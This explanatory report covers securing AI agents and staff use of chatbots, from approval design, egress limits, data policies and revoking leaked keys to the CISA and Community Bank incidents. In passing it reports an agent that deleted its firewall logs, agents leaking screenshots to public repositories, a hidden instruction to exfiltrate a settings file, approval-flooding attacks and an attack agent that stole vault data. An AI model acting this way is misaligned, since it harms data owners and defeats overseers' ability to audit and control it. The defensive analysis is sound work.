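*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to an action's effects. The agent finished all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, so well-targeted approval need not be a great burden. However, the approvers were simulated, and real people may be slower or less consistent. When an attacker flooded a simulated approver with requests, the attack always succeeded unless the system limited the requests. With limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials for most designs.

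A company can check whether people actually review requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to approve, how often they refuse or edit a request, and how good a sample of their reviews is. If an engineer approves 300 requests in a row in two seconds each, the company effectively has no approval step. The paper also describes a test in which the company slips in a clearly wrong proposal, sees whether the reviewer notices, and blocks the action either way.

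### Outgoing connections and logs

An agent that has read something confidential can leak it outside the company only if it has a way to send it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. If the reminders agent can connect only to the code server, the messaging service and the model's provider, a hidden instruction to send the settings file to an unknown website will fail. Kenney and colleagues add that the gateway should block redirects that would carry a credential or sensitive results elsewhere.

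A list of permitted destinations doesn't stop a leak that goes through one of them. The agents that published screenshots in public repositories used GitHub, which few software companies could leave off their list. To stop them, a company would need a policy rule against creating public repositories. An agent that answers bug reports has to be able to write to customers, and could put a password in its reply.

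Logs record what passed through the other controls. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing from them login headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses, and links that grant access to anyone who has them. The logs should keep the connector the agent used, the policy decision, and an identifier that ties related entries together.

The agent should not be able to edit these logs, or it could delete them, as the patching agent did with its company's firewall logs. Someone also has to act on what the logs show. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt the agent.

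### What the official guidance covers

In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, but it has not finished its guidance on AI agents. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the token guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for API access.

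In their February draft paper, Booth and colleagues ask questions about agent identity but set no rules. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a NIST conference session in November, that the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. NIST was then still planning the project to demonstrate how to identify agents and authorise their actions.

OWASP's list of MCP risks, as Kenney and colleagues summarise it, includes credentials written into code, long-lived tokens, and secrets left in a model's memory or logs. OWASP also advises developers to handle privileged operations in ordinary code, so that the model never sees the token. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August.

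A company can limit what an agent can reach without waiting for a standard written for agents. NIST says tightly scoped tokens that work for only one service are already possible, and that many of the problems it sees with agents have existed in identity systems for decades.

### Broken workflows and cost

Tight limits will sometimes stop legitimate work. If the company's tests take 40 minutes to run, a 15-minute token will expire before they finish. The company could renew the token automatically while the tests run, or issue one that lasts an hour. A one-hour token still lasts only 1/2,160 as long as a 90-day one, so the company has little reason to insist on 15 minutes if that disrupts work every day.

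Limits that are too tight can also make security worse. An engineer whose agent keeps failing may go back to running it under her own login, which removes most of the controls. NIST expects that people using agents outside work will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is also easy, and the same is probably true at work. When an agent needs more access, an administrator should be able to grant a narrow permission within minutes.

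A small company may not be able to afford staff to run a vault and a policy system. It can start with cheaper measures, such as replacing the administrator key with tokens that have narrow permissions, giving the agent its own account and moving old keys out of the files the agent reads. These mostly require changing settings in products it already pays for. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends extending existing identity systems instead of replacing them. A vault becomes more worthwhile as agents connect to more services, each with its own key.

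The simplest control is to withhold access the agent doesn't need. If the agent can do the task with invented records, nobody has to build a connector, a policy rule or an approval screen for the real ones.

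## Company rules on what staff may give to AI tools

A company can restrict an unreleased design to the team working on it, but an engineer on that team can still copy the text into a chatbot in a few seconds. A written policy specifies which information staff may enter into which tool. Staff are unlikely to read ten pages before pasting something, so the core of the policy should fit on one screen.

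### Building the policy

A company starts by classifying its information. GitLab, which sells software for storing and building code, publishes its classification standard in its staff handbook. Green information can be public, yellow covers routine internal messages, orange covers personal data and the company's own intellectual property, and red covers the data customers keep on its platform. A system that holds several classes of information gets the highest class among them.

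The company then lists the tools staff may use, by account type as well as by brand. An employee told only that "Copilot is fine" could easily open the wrong one, because several products share the name. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* distinguishes Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product for organisations, from Microsoft Copilot, a public tool for individuals. Staff at Australia's Department of Finance may use the first with information up to PROTECTED, a security classification, but may enter only unclassified information up to OFFICIAL into public tools. A third product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, has the same limit as the public tools, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*.

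The last step is to decide which AI tools may receive each class of information. The engineer's employer might use the table below if its contract for company accounts prevents the text staff enter from being used to train AI models.

| Class and example | Personal chatbot account | Company chatbot account | Company coding agent in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: help pages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
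| Internal: notes from a team meeting | No | Yes | Yes, if the task needs them |
| Confidential: source code, next year's design | No | Yes | Yes, but only the repository for the task |
| Restricted: patient records | No | No | Only with an exception |

The engineer may use the company chatbot, but not her personal chatbot account, to summarize the design document. If a clinic's bug report names a patient, she must treat the whole report as restricted until she removes everything that identifies the patient.

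A separate rule should bar staff from putting credentials into any prompt. GitLab instead gives each credential the class of the most sensitive data it protects. GitLab's *AI tool selection*, a guide for its support staff, includes credentials among the red data that the company's own assistant, GitLab Duo, may handle. This approach is consistent, but it requires staff to know everything a credential gives access to, and they often don't. A complete ban is easier to follow, and it hardly inconveniences staff if a vault can supply the credential.

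The same guide is ambiguous about customer data. It marks Glean, a search tool, as safe for customer data but approves it only up to orange, although the classification standard puts customers' own data in red. "Customer data" here may mean information about customers, such as billing contacts, which is orange, but a support worker in a hurry could think it includes customers' own data.

Some legitimate work will need exceptions to the table. To find out why the reminders go out late, the engineer's agent may need real delivery records, which contain patients' phone numbers. The person responsible for the patient records should decide whether to allow this, because the engineer's manager mainly wants the fault fixed. That person might let the agent read the delivery times for two days, with the phone numbers removed. GitLab has a standing exception with similar limits. Support staff may copy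 red customer data to a company laptop for an open support case, but they must record what they did in the ticket and delete the data once they resolve the case.

The policy should also tell staff how to report a mistake. GitLab has an emergency email address for anyone who loses a device containing credentials, and its security team handles those messages immediately. The engineer's employer could use one address for both lost laptops and keys pasted into AI tools. The engineer should say what kind of secret she pasted, where and when, without repeating the secret itself.

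Staff may not report their mistakes if they expect punishment. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their AI use. A company that wants early reports should promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly.

### Enforcing the rules

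Each rule needs a control behind it, and each control has gaps.

| Rule | Control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use only listed tools | Block other AI sites on company devices | Personal phones and sites too new for the block list |
| Use the company account | Provide managed accounts and reject personal sign-ins | Services that cannot tell the two apart |
| Put no credentials in prompts | DLP that blocks text in the format of a key | Passwords that look like ordinary words |
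| Keep confidential text in approved tools | A warning before the text leaves | People who click through it |
| Report mistakes | Logs that help establish what left | Anything sent from an unmanaged device |

Data-loss prevention software can recognise a confidential file by its label, by comparing it with known documents, or by searching it for patterns such as card numbers. Many of these tools were designed to check files when someone emails, uploads or copies them. If the engineer pastes four paragraphs of the design document into a chatbot, there is no file to check. The text is sent without the label, in an encrypted web request. It may also be too short to match the original document, or she may have reworded it.

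To catch pasted text, the software has to read it in the browser before it is sent, or decrypt web traffic at a company gateway. Either way, the employer may see private things that staff type, so it should tell them what it monitors and limit who can read the records.

Agents are harder to monitor than chatbots. Canale and Soulis note that network controls could inspect text sent to a web chatbot, but an agent's traffic may look like any other program's encrypted connection. They built a detector for Windows computers that combines several clues, including which AI service a program contacts and which tools the user has installed. The detector shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

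In a test on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, the detector detected every agent in most runs. An agent that connected only now and then appeared in about one scan in three. The detector scans every hour, so if each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of finding that agent, eight scans would miss it about 4% of the time. An agent that someone runs once for five minutes could go undetected.

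Warnings can help when software cannot reliably classify text as sensitive. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* tested an on-screen panel that intercepts sensitive text before it reaches a chatbot.

In this 2026 study of ten people, only one tried to protect sensitive information without the panel, and that person gave up in later tasks. With the panel, nine tried to submit sensitive details. Three of them anonymised everything it flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Participants made little effort to protect details the panel missed. The sample is tiny, but the results support blocking what software can recognise with confidence, such as a key, and using warnings for the rest.

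### The exception for CISA's acting director

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, already restricted what staff could give to AI tools when CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded documents to ChatGPT in 2025. From 2023, DHS let staff use commercial chatbots with public information only, according to *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024). In May 2025 it cut off all commercial AI tools because it suspected staff of using them with sensitive data, according to a Reuters report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025).

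Gottumukkala joined CISA that month and soon asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, three officials told Politico, which broke the story in January 2026. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes Politico's report in detail. The uploads included contracting documents marked "for official use only", though none were classified. Security software raised several alerts in the first week of August alone. Senior DHS officials reviewed the possible damage, but their conclusions are not public.

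CISA replied that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". Hansen notes in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception* that the agency's dates differ from Politico's. CISA said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under an exception that some other employees also had. Both accounts could be right if the software flagged July uploads late, but no one can check either without the logs.

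DHS already had an internal chatbot, DHSChat, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* lists "for official use only" material among the data allowed in it. The marking alone would not have kept the contracting papers out of DHSChat, though a further restriction could have.

The exception let Gottumukkala use ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether it specified which documents he could upload. Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala to ask what guidance he had received on the scope of his use, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files. Freestone (2026), in *CISA’s ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, argues that approving a tool is different from governing each action someone takes with it. An exception should therefore specify the permitted data as well as the tool, and give an end date.

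Exceptions are harder to refuse when a senior person asks for them. One unnamed official told Politico that Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand into making them give him ChatGPT". The account is hostile, but few employees would find it easy to refuse the head of their own agency. Someone who does not report to the requester should decide, which here meant someone at DHS. Senior people also see more sensitive documents than most staff, so their exceptions should, if anything, be narrower.

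The monitoring seems to have worked on the acting director as it would have on anyone else. Companies should keep monitoring staff who have exceptions to the rules, though an alert that arrives after an upload can't retrieve the document.

Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported in February that Gottumukkala had moved to a post at DHS headquarters. He had already faced several other controversies, including a failed polygraph test, so the move is weak evidence that DHS punished him for the uploads.

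In a survey by BlackFog, a security vendor, 69% of top executives were happy to put speed before privacy in many cases, according to ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*. The survey measured attitudes, and the CISA case alone can't show that executives break AI rules more than other staff, but staff may well adopt their executives' attitudes.

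### Banning tools or supplying them

A ban on AI tools, like Samsung's in 2023, is quick to introduce and may be sensible while a company negotiates a contract. But staff still have the work they were using the tools for, and many have a phone the company doesn't control, so they may keep using the tools there.

DHS offered alternatives to the tools it banned. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) told Coast Guard staff to stop using commercial tools for work immediately and directed them to three government ones. It also offered optional training on DHSChat that week. Gottumukkala's request for ChatGPT shows that an approved tool doesn't satisfy everyone. His reason is not public, but a company that gets such a request should find out what its own tool lacks.

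Figures from vendors suggest that many people do switch when they have an approved account. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring cloud services, found that the share of AI users with personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while use of company accounts grew. European figures in DigiWorld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* show a similar change and make it possible to separate the groups:

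| Accounts used | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 72% | 28% |
| Company only | 21% | 57% |
| Both | 7% | 15% |

The article gives totals for personal use (79%, then 43%) and company use (28%, then 72%), and the share of people who switch between the two. Subtracting the switchers from each total gives the other rows, and each column adds up to 100%. The share using only personal accounts fell by more than half, but the share using both doubled, and these people still use personal accounts for some of their work despite having an approved tool.

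Many organisations also block AI applications, but unapproved use continues. Netskope found that nine in ten organisations blocked at least one AI application, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*. The average organisation recorded 223 AI-related data policy violations a month, more than twice as many as a year earlier, even though personal accounts became less common. The increase may have occurred because staff used AI more or because monitoring software checked more of their activity.

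None of these figures come from an experiment that assigned some companies a ban and others an approved tool. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline, but that result depends on the numbers the model's designers chose. The evidence favours supplying a tool, mainly because so many people moved to company accounts when they could. The company should still ban staff from putting non-public information into personal accounts, since the approved tool gives them a realistic way to comply.

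A less restrictive rule can work for low-risk information. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tells government staff not to enter personal information, or anything classified OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above, into public AI tools. They can still use these tools for routine official material, subject to their own agency's rules. The engineer's employer could likewise treat some internal information, such as a draft agenda, as public for this purpose, but staff would then have to judge more borderline cases.

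### What training changes

Companies usually teach these rules in an annual security course. The best evidence on whether such courses work comes from phishing, because an employer can send staff a fake message and count who clicks.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Staff who clicked on a fake phishing link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error page. The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, equivalent to about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 fake messages.

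The choice of message affected click rates much more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31.0% on one about the vacation policy. Staff who had completed the annual course in the previous month did no better than those who had last taken it over a year earlier.

One reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Staff who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

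An earlier company study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found no benefit from voluntary training after a failed phishing test. In the half of participants who were offered the training, 801 people clicked on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that such training works mainly as a periodic reminder of the threat, because employees rarely read the content.

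*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of many kinds of security training. The average effect was 1.02 standard deviations on predictors of behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes, but 0.36 on behaviour itself. The 95% confidence interval for behaviour ran from -0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be nothing or fairly large. Prümmer and colleagues conclude that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour, which is a stronger claim than this interval supports.

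None of these studies measured what staff paste into chatbots. Phishing works by deceiving people who mostly know the rule, whereas an engineer may paste source code into the wrong account because nobody told her which one was approved. A short lesson could prevent that mistake. If she knows the rule but is in a hurry, a reminder in the browser as she pastes is more promising than another annual course.

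### Rules at companies that build AI

AI developers also have to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't revoke the copy as it could a stolen key.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that access to the model's weights required authorisation from two people. It also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Weights are large files, so slowing their transfer gives the security team more time to notice a theft. Anthropic's security standard was meant mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not cover sophisticated insiders, including staff with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, who may be among the people best placed to steal them.

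California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their approach to securing unreleased model weights against people inside and outside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a published commitment may still be weak.

GitLab, which both sells and uses AI tools, describes its rules for everyday access in its *AI Continuity Plan*. When an AI supplier requires an account, GitLab creates a corporate one, tracks which employees can use it, and limits access to those with a need to know. It also separates access to development accounts from access to the accounts behind its live products.

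GitLab also sets data limits for its internal agents. One agent, which investigates logs and settings from customers' systems, may handle red data on the local machine, but its connection to Glean may carry only orange data. A table that gives each tool a single class couldn't show this difference. If the engineer's employer lets an agent read confidential source code and also post to a public site, the employer needs a separate rule for each connection.

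## After an exposure: revoking, investigating and reporting

At 10:00 one Monday, the engineer at the booking-software company pastes a settings file into her personal chatbot account, forgetting that it contains the API key for the text-messaging service. She notices at 10:20 and writes to the company's emergency address. The security team then has five things to do, roughly in this order:

1. Revoke the key.
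2. Issue a new key and install it in every program that used the old one. Reminders will fail until the team finishes this.
3. Search for other copies of the old key in repositories, logs, support tickets and saved chats.
4. Read the messaging service's logs from 10:00 until the revocation, looking for requests that the company's own programs did not make.
5. Work out the key's reach. If a thief could have used it to read another credential, replace that one too.

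Many services let a customer hold two working keys at once, so the team could avoid an outage by installing the new key before revoking the old one. This is reasonable if the switch takes a few minutes and no outsider seems to have used the leaked key. If the logs already show an outsider's requests, the team should revoke the leaked key immediately, because a missing reminder harms patients less than a fraudulent one.

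Searching for copies of a revoked key is still useful because people who leave one secret in a file often leave others beside it. The search should include internal code. GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain a leak.

The team should save the logs early, since many services delete them after a few weeks. It should also look for anything a thief might have left behind, such as a spare key. A thief can make one if the stolen key can create other keys, and the spare may keep working after the company revokes the original. After its breach in April, Vercel told customers to check their activity logs and recent deployments (newly published versions of their sites), and to delete any deployments they were unsure about. Vercel's wider review of its logs also found a few customer accounts with signs of a compromise that seemed unrelated to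 the April breach.

### Why deletion is not enough

The messaging service accepts any key on its list of valid keys, and deleting a chat or a commit doesn't change that list.

Closing an account can fail in the same way. The intruder who got into Vercel through an employee's AI tool took customers' passwords and keys for other services. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not remove the risk, because the stolen secrets might still give access to their live systems, and told them to rotate the secrets first. Rotating first is also easier, because a project's settings page lists the secrets to replace. A customer who deletes the project first may have to reconstruct that list from memory.

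In mid-May 2026, an attacker used secrets stolen from Microsoft's automated build jobs on GitHub to publish malicious packages on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The packages were soon removed. But according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, Microsoft apparently never replaced the stolen secrets, and the same attacker appears to have used them again to compromise 73 of its repositories. Forty-nine of the repositories belonged to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. This account comes from a security firm and a malware-analysis site, and Microsoft may know of another explanation.

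Deleting an exposed settings file is still worthwhile after revoking the credentials in it, because a stranger might learn from the rest of the file where the customer database is and which account name to try.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found in public code and confirmed as working in 2022. It reports that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and about 64% in January 2026. At that pace, the number still working would take nearly eight more years to halve.

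Newer leaked secrets are only slightly more likely to still work. GitGuardian reports that 66% of secrets from 2023 are still valid, compared with 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. Owners who replace a leaked secret therefore seem to do it fairly soon, and most of the rest seem never to replace it. GitGuardian says owners leave leaked secrets in place because they fear outages. That is plausible, but many owners may not know about the leak.

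These are a vendor's figures, and not every working secret is dangerous. Some probably open abandoned test accounts, and GitGuardian says that many have little impact. Its test also misses some secrets that matter, such as the password to a database that accepts connections only from inside the company. An outsider can't check that password, but an intruder already inside could use it. GitGuardian says that a company that deals only with secrets it can confirm as valid would miss 46% of the critical ones. A team should therefore replace a leaked secret without waiting for proof that it works.

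Attackers have become quicker at finding and trying exposed keys. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian and written by one of its employees, describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November. An AI agent built on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing defences by attacking them, searched public code on GitHub. It found an application's secret and logged in to Microsoft's identity service as that application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was copying data from the victim's vault. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's API, it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

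The five minutes are counted from the start of the search. The secret could have been public for years before that, so the case doesn't support the headline's claim about a race with the security team. If so, the greater danger is to the old secrets in GitGuardian's retest, because an agent can look with little effort for keys that no human thief had bothered to find. According to the same article, the FBI has reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to obtaining privileged access in under three hours.

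GitGuardian also catalogued about 45 attack tools of this kind and found that only four came with a dedicated secrets scanner. The others rely on general abilities, such as running commands and fetching web pages, which GitGuardian considers enough to find secrets. To test this, it planted nine credentials in a simulated repository, putting some in the commit history and on side branches, where they would remain if a developer cleaned up only the current files.

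### When product information leaks

If the engineer had pasted the design for next year's product instead, the team would have nothing to revoke. She should first save a copy of the conversation for the company's lawyers, so the team knows exactly what she disclosed. She should then delete the chat, the uploaded file, any memory the AI saved from them and any shared links. The company should ask the provider to confirm the deletion in writing and to say whether anyone read the text or used it for training.

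The contract for a company account may oblige the provider to do this. If she used her personal account, the agreement is between her and the provider, which may still agree to help but has no contractual duty to the company to do so. National Law Review makes a similar point about financial firms, which must bind their service providers by contract to protect customer data. The firm has no such contract for a tool that an employee adopted without approval, but it is still responsible for the tool's access to the data.

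The company also has to protect its trade secrets legally. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has value because others don't know it. Pasting a document into a private chat once probably doesn't end that protection, though a court could look at the provider's terms and at how the company treated the document. A prompt deletion request would help show that the company took secrecy seriously, while failing to act after repeated pastes would suggest that it didn't.

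If the design has become public, the company may need to change its plans, for example by announcing the product early or dropping a feature that a rival could now copy before launch. It should talk to a patent lawyer at once if any of the design might be patentable, because publication before filing usually rules out a European patent, whereas US law gives the inventor a year to file. These steps aren't worth taking if the provider has already deleted the leaked material and nobody else saw it.

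### The Community Bank filing

Community Bank, in Pennsylvania, had a leak of customer data that it couldn't revoke. On May 5, 2026, it learned that certain customer information had been put through an AI application it had not authorised, according to the *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) from its parent company, CB Financial Services. US public companies use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between their regular reports. The data included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. People can rarely change their Social Security number and can never change their date of birth, so a thief could misuse them for decades.

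Tearsheet's *Why banks can't policy their way out of shadow AI* describes a bank employee who uploaded a file of customer data while preparing a presentation. The bank had an approved AI tool, but the employee used a personal account on a personal device.

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the four days start when the company judges the incident material, which can be later than the day it discovers it. The company can't delay that judgment to gain time, because the rule requires it to decide without unreasonable delay. CB Financial Services judged its incident material on Thursday, May 7, so its deadline was Wednesday, May 13. It filed on Monday, May 11.

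There was no known attacker, customers could still use their accounts, and the payment systems worked. The company did not expect a material effect on its finances, but it judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and an investor might well care that a bank had lost control of its customers' identity details, even if its next financial results looked normal. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in 2023, it also said that an accidental exposure could count as a cybersecurity incident.

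Wilson Sonsini describes the filing as the first under Item 1.05 to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool instead of an outside attack. Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC's Radar* cites a dataset of 153 cybersecurity filings in which this was the only Item 1.05 filing to expressly rule out a material financial effect. The filing reflects one company's judgment, and neither the SEC nor a court has ruled that every upload of this kind is material. Uploading a file with 20 customers' names would probably not be material.

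Later news was mostly good for the bank. Pape's *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (2026) reported on June 8 that the bank said it had reached the AI vendor before a model could train on the data. Tearsheet adds that the bank got the data deleted. That removes one way the details could have spread, but it doesn't establish whether anyone at the vendor had seen them. Associated Press' *CB Financial Services* (2026) reports that the parent company earned $4.3 million in the quarter that included the incident, and that its revenue after interest costs matched analysts' forecasts. These results fit the company's prediction about its finances, but legal costs can take much longer to appear, and several plaintiffs' law firms had announced investigations by late May.

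Item 1.05 may not last, because the SEC has received a joint petition to rescind it. Without the requirement, investors would have had to rely on the company's general duties of disclosure, and the public might have heard about the upload only through the letters to customers.

### Other duties to report

One leak can trigger several reporting deadlines, and they don't all run from the same moment. The table lists the main ones that could apply to a bank, another financial company or the engineer's employer.

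| Rule | Who has to be told | When the clock starts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05, for public companies | Investors | The company judges the incident material | 4 business days |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The data-protection regulator | The company becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours |
| US state breach laws | The people affected and, in many states, a state authority | Discovery or determination of a breach | Typically 30 to 90 days |
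| Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, for financial companies other than banks | The commission, if the breach affects at least 500 consumers | Discovery | 30 days |
| HIPAA, for a supplier that handles US clinics' patient records | The clinic | Discovery | 60 days |

If the GDPR had covered Community Bank's data, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed on Friday, May 8, before its parent company filed anything. The GDPR exempts breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk, but a breach exposing a list of identity numbers would be unlikely to qualify. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell those affected. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the regulator only when the risk is high, so a company should check which version applies.

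Because the engineer's employer holds patient records on behalf of clinics, the clinics would report the exposure to the regulator under the GDPR, and the company would have to tell the clinics without undue delay. Its contracts might require faster notice than the law does.

A leaked key doesn't trigger these privacy rules unless it exposes personal data, so whether the company has to notify anyone can depend on its logs. If they show that nobody used the messaging key between 10:00 and its revocation, the company probably has nothing to report. If the service keeps no logs, the company can't show that the key went unused. HIPAA presumes that an improper disclosure of patient data is a breach unless the company can demonstrate a low probability that the data was compromised. A company with poor logs could therefore have to send thousands of people alarming letters even if nobody stole their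 data.

Notices can also lead to lawsuits. Wilson Sonsini notes that some states let each customer claim a fixed sum without proving harm, which adds up quickly for a bank. Shareholders might also sue, arguing that the board failed to ensure adequate controls. In either kind of case, lawyers would probably ask whether the company had a policy on AI tools and enforced it.

### Why punishing honest reports delays revocation

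The security team could revoke the engineer's key by 10:30 only because she told them about it at 10:20. If she had expected to lose her job, she might have deleted the chat and said nothing. The key would then have kept working until the next routine rotation, perhaps 90 days later.

Monitoring can sometimes replace a report, but not when an employee uses a personal device, as in the Community Bank upload. The customer file presumably had to leave the bank's systems to reach the device, and data-loss prevention software might have detected that transfer. If the software misses a transfer like this, the employee may be the only person who knows about the upload.

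The evidence that punishment delays reports is mostly indirect. The survey that Canale and Soulis cite shows that many employees conceal their AI use, but it doesn't show that they do so out of fear of punishment or that they would also hide a leaked key. It is unclear from the published accounts of the Community Bank case whether the employee came forward. Settling the question would require comparing how quickly similar companies revoke leaked keys under strict and lenient rules.

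Aviation regulators have for decades encouraged people to report mistakes by limiting the penalties for those who do. Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A company could adopt a similar rule with a much shorter deadline, because attackers can do damage with a leaked key within minutes. For example, it might promise not to discipline anyone who reports an accidental leak within an hour of noticing it.

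Such a promise might make staff careless, but it need not protect someone who copies chip designs for a start-up, as Linwei Ding did, or who ignores the same warning every week. The bank employee is a harder case. They passed over an approved tool, perhaps knowingly, but as far as anyone has reported, they were only trying to make a presentation. An employer could fairly discipline someone for that, but should go easier on a person who owns up the same morning than on one who waits to be caught.

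The bank should also ask why the employee avoided the approved tool. Corey Gross, who runs data and AI at the banking-software company Q2 Holdings, told Tearsheet that employees who do this are showing their managers that the approved tool "isn't getting the job done". Gross sells software to banks, and the employee's reason isn't public. A bank is more likely to learn the reason if the employee isn't afraid to give it.
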